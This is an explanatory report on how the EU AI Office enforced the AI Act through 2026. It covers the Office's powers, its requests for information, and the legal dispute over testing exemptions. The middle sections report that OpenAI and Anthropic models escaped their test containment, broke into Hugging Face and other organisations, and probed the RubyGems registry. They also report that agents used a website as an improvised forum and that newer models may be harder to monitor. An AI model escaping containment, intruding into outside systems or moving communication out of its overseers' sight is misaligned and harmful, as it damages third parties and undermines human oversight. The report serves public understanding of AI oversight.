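- systems related to products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- certain systems provided by police and border authorities or by banks;
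- systems for the administration of justice.

Organisations that only use a system, such as a hospital with a ChatGPT subscription, also stay under national supervision. The exceptions probably helped win over governments that had objected to moving more enforcement to Brussels.

National authorities can still influence cases that have moved to the Office. If an authority has good reason to suspect an infringement, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must reply within four months with its plans or its reasons for not acting. The Office must also notify a country's authority before taking a system off that country's market. If an authority cannot complete its own investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the Office to obtain that information. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

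For the systems in its remit, such as ChatGPT, the Office has some powers that the Act does not give it for the models they run on. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. It can also charge the company for the cost of an investigation that finds an infringement. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. For models, Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but does not specify when the Commission may impose them or how high they can be.

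The amended text assigns decisions on AI systems, including fines, to the Office itself. But the commissioners, or officials they delegate the task to, probably have to approve these decisions, because the Act's references to the Office still mean the Commission.

For now, the Office has few rules to enforce against these systems, because the omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those linked to products with their own safety rules. Until then, its work on systems mainly concerns banned practices and transparency, such as the duty to mark AI-generated content. A new ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.

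The European Parliament and Council also added a sentence requiring that the Office receive "adequate resources" for enforcement, which partly addresses Novelli and colleagues' complaint about its resources. But the sentence applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Office must still compete for money and staff in the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

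## What the Office has done with its powers since August 2026

By the time its powers took effect, the AI Office had opened three channels for information about AI companies. Anyone can use the complaint tool to report an alleged infringement by the provider of an AI system the Office supervises, such as ChatGPT. People who work with a provider can use the whistleblower tool, which also covers general-purpose AI models. Downstream providers can use a third channel. The Office promises to treat all this information confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

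The whistleblower tool may prove the most useful of these for the rules on systemic risk, because few people outside a company can see how it tests a model before release. The complaint tool covers finished systems, not the models inside them. Complaints about most other systems go to national authorities, which many countries were late in setting up. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

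### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know the date, and other reports are consistent with it. On 26 August Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some reports date her confirmation to 29 August, but they probably mean a LinkedIn post she published the following weekend, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quoted.

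A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests. Reports differ slightly on what the Commission asked. According to Euractiv, it asked the 30 companies about copyright, while developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. Borak describes a single set of requests about safety, security and training. Most likely, all the companies received questions about the duties of every provider, and those with systemic-risk models received extra ones. Mätzler reports such extra questions on Article 55.

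The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright. The Office therefore seems to have started with companies that were visibly behind on compliance.

On safety, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including how they physically protect the computers that hold it. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October, she added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

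The Commission did not name any of the companies it wrote to in August. Virkkunen said some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, while others had not because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The Commission has since confirmed sending requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but those concern the incidents described below.

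The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. "Simple" probably refers to their legal form. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. These incidents involved cyberattacks and loss of control, which are both on the Commission's list of systemic risks.

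Brando Benifei, one of the two members of Parliament who steered the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. He reportedly called on the Office to use its powers more actively.

Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, telling reporters that both companies had informed the Commission privately before going public, and that it might follow up more formally (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). If the companies did inform it, Benifei was wrong about the Commission, though Parliament and the public may well have learned of the case from the blog post. His complaint also has a broader point, that the Office knew only what the companies chose to tell it. In July the Office could not yet compel them to say more.

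On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson said the Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

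OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face case to the Office, but it did not report another case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv concluded that the company might be interpreting its duty to report "serious incidents" rather narrowly. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

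The narrow reading is at least arguable. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that enters someone else's system, copies some data and leaves does not clearly cause any of these. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover future ones. The Office therefore cannot rely on incident reports alone to learn about escapes and has to ask about them as well.

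### The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies had given the Office documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Office had sent them.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, meaning that it had escaped the closed environment in which the company was running it. The Office also asked whether any of these instances had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The questions suggest that the Office still lacked this information.

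The word "all" matters because a company could otherwise describe one well-known incident honestly and in detail but omit a smaller one that nobody outside had noticed. It could do so without penalty if it provided the documents voluntarily, but an incomplete answer to a formal request can lead to a fine. The Office probably asked about effects in the EU because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", and it can justify action more easily if a model broke into a European organisation.

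The Commission seems to have asked both companies for more information later in the autumn. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, summarised a report by the news site Rapporteur about the Commission's requests, including one for information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, a company could improve its test environment and still fail to notice the next model that tries to leave it.

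### What the scientific panel contributed

The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, in a personal capacity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen, who told members about the first requests for information. That day Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that she was urging companies, though not ordering them, to release their newest models only after successful safety tests.

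According to the European Commission, the panel contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after that meeting. The first request had gone out by 9 October, so the panel's questions were probably part of the later round. The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel. Outside experts are useful here because someone who has run such tests knows which records a company should have, and can ask for them by name instead of accepting a general assurance that the test environment was secure.

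The panel met again on 23 November, five months after its appointment and in person for the first time. In the morning the Office reported on its enforcement actions and explained where it needed scientific advice. In the afternoon members discussed how to define their first projects, on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission has not announced any qualified alert from the panel about a systemic risk.

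### Does the AI Act cover incidents during tests?

Both sets of break-ins happened while the companies were testing their models, and some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to testing at all. They rely on Article 2, which contains two relevant exemptions:

- Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
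- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

The exemption for research models probably does not help OpenAI or Anthropic much, because both develop models to sell. The exemption for testing before release is a more serious obstacle to the Commission, but it has a good purpose. Companies test models to find dangerous behaviour before customers do, and a company that risked a fine each time a test went wrong might test less or choose easier tests.

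But this exemption ends when the model reaches the market, so the Act covers tests that developers run on models they have already released. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life, so a company may not be able to escape the Act by calling an updated version a new model. Whether the Act applies therefore depends largely on which models broke out and whether customers in the EU could already use them.

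The exception for real-world testing probably does not apply here, even though the models reached real organisations. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to keep their models inside a simulated environment but failed.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking gave Bloomberg a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Article 55 gives this some support because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would have little effect if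 nothing before release could count. The article's duty to protect models could also apply.

On this argument, the Commission would use a failed test as evidence that the company had assessed its risks badly or protected its models poorly when it already had a systemic-risk model on the EU market. It would not be punishing the company for the failed test itself.

Article 55 attaches these duties to particular models, which creates a difficulty. If a company sells model A in the EU and its unreleased model B breaks out during a test, the company could say that B was exempt and that its risk assessment for A was sound. The Commission would have to connect the incident to A, for instance by showing that the company used the same inadequate test environment for both models, or that A was capable of the same behaviour. If the company later released B, the Commission could also ask whether B's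 risk assessment took the incident into account.

The argument from risk assessment therefore seems stronger where the model was already on sale, or closely related to one that was, and the lawyers' objection seems stronger for an experimental model that the company never released. The Commission's question about what the companies have changed since the incidents makes sense because it concerns how they manage risk now. Asking about current practice also helps because the Commission could not yet impose fines when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents, although the duties in Article 55 already applied. A company might argue that the Commission cannot fine it for anything it did before 2 August 2026.

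The Office has continued to gather facts during the dispute, since both companies have replied to its requests. If a company contests a fine, the Court of Justice will make the final ruling on what Article 2 exempts.

### The position on 6 December 2026

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter. Stanciuc reported that a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic".

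These two statements are compatible because officials can prepare a case while they read the replies. But the Bloomberg report relies on unnamed sources, and the replies could still change the Commission's plans. Some earlier reports said the Commission was already "investigating" the two companies. That is true in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Commission had not opened the formal proceedings that must come before a fine.

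In an open letter to the European Council, made up of the leaders of the EU countries, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on the EU to follow the requests with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Others who joined them included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter, which Uuk summarises, also asks the EU to build the capacity to check what providers say about their own models.

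This second demand points to a weakness in what the Office has done so far. A request for information produces the company's own account of what happened. The threat of a fine makes that account more reliable, but the Office would have to evaluate the models to test it. By 6 December the Commission had not announced any such evaluation, any order to change or withdraw a model, or any fine under the AI Act.
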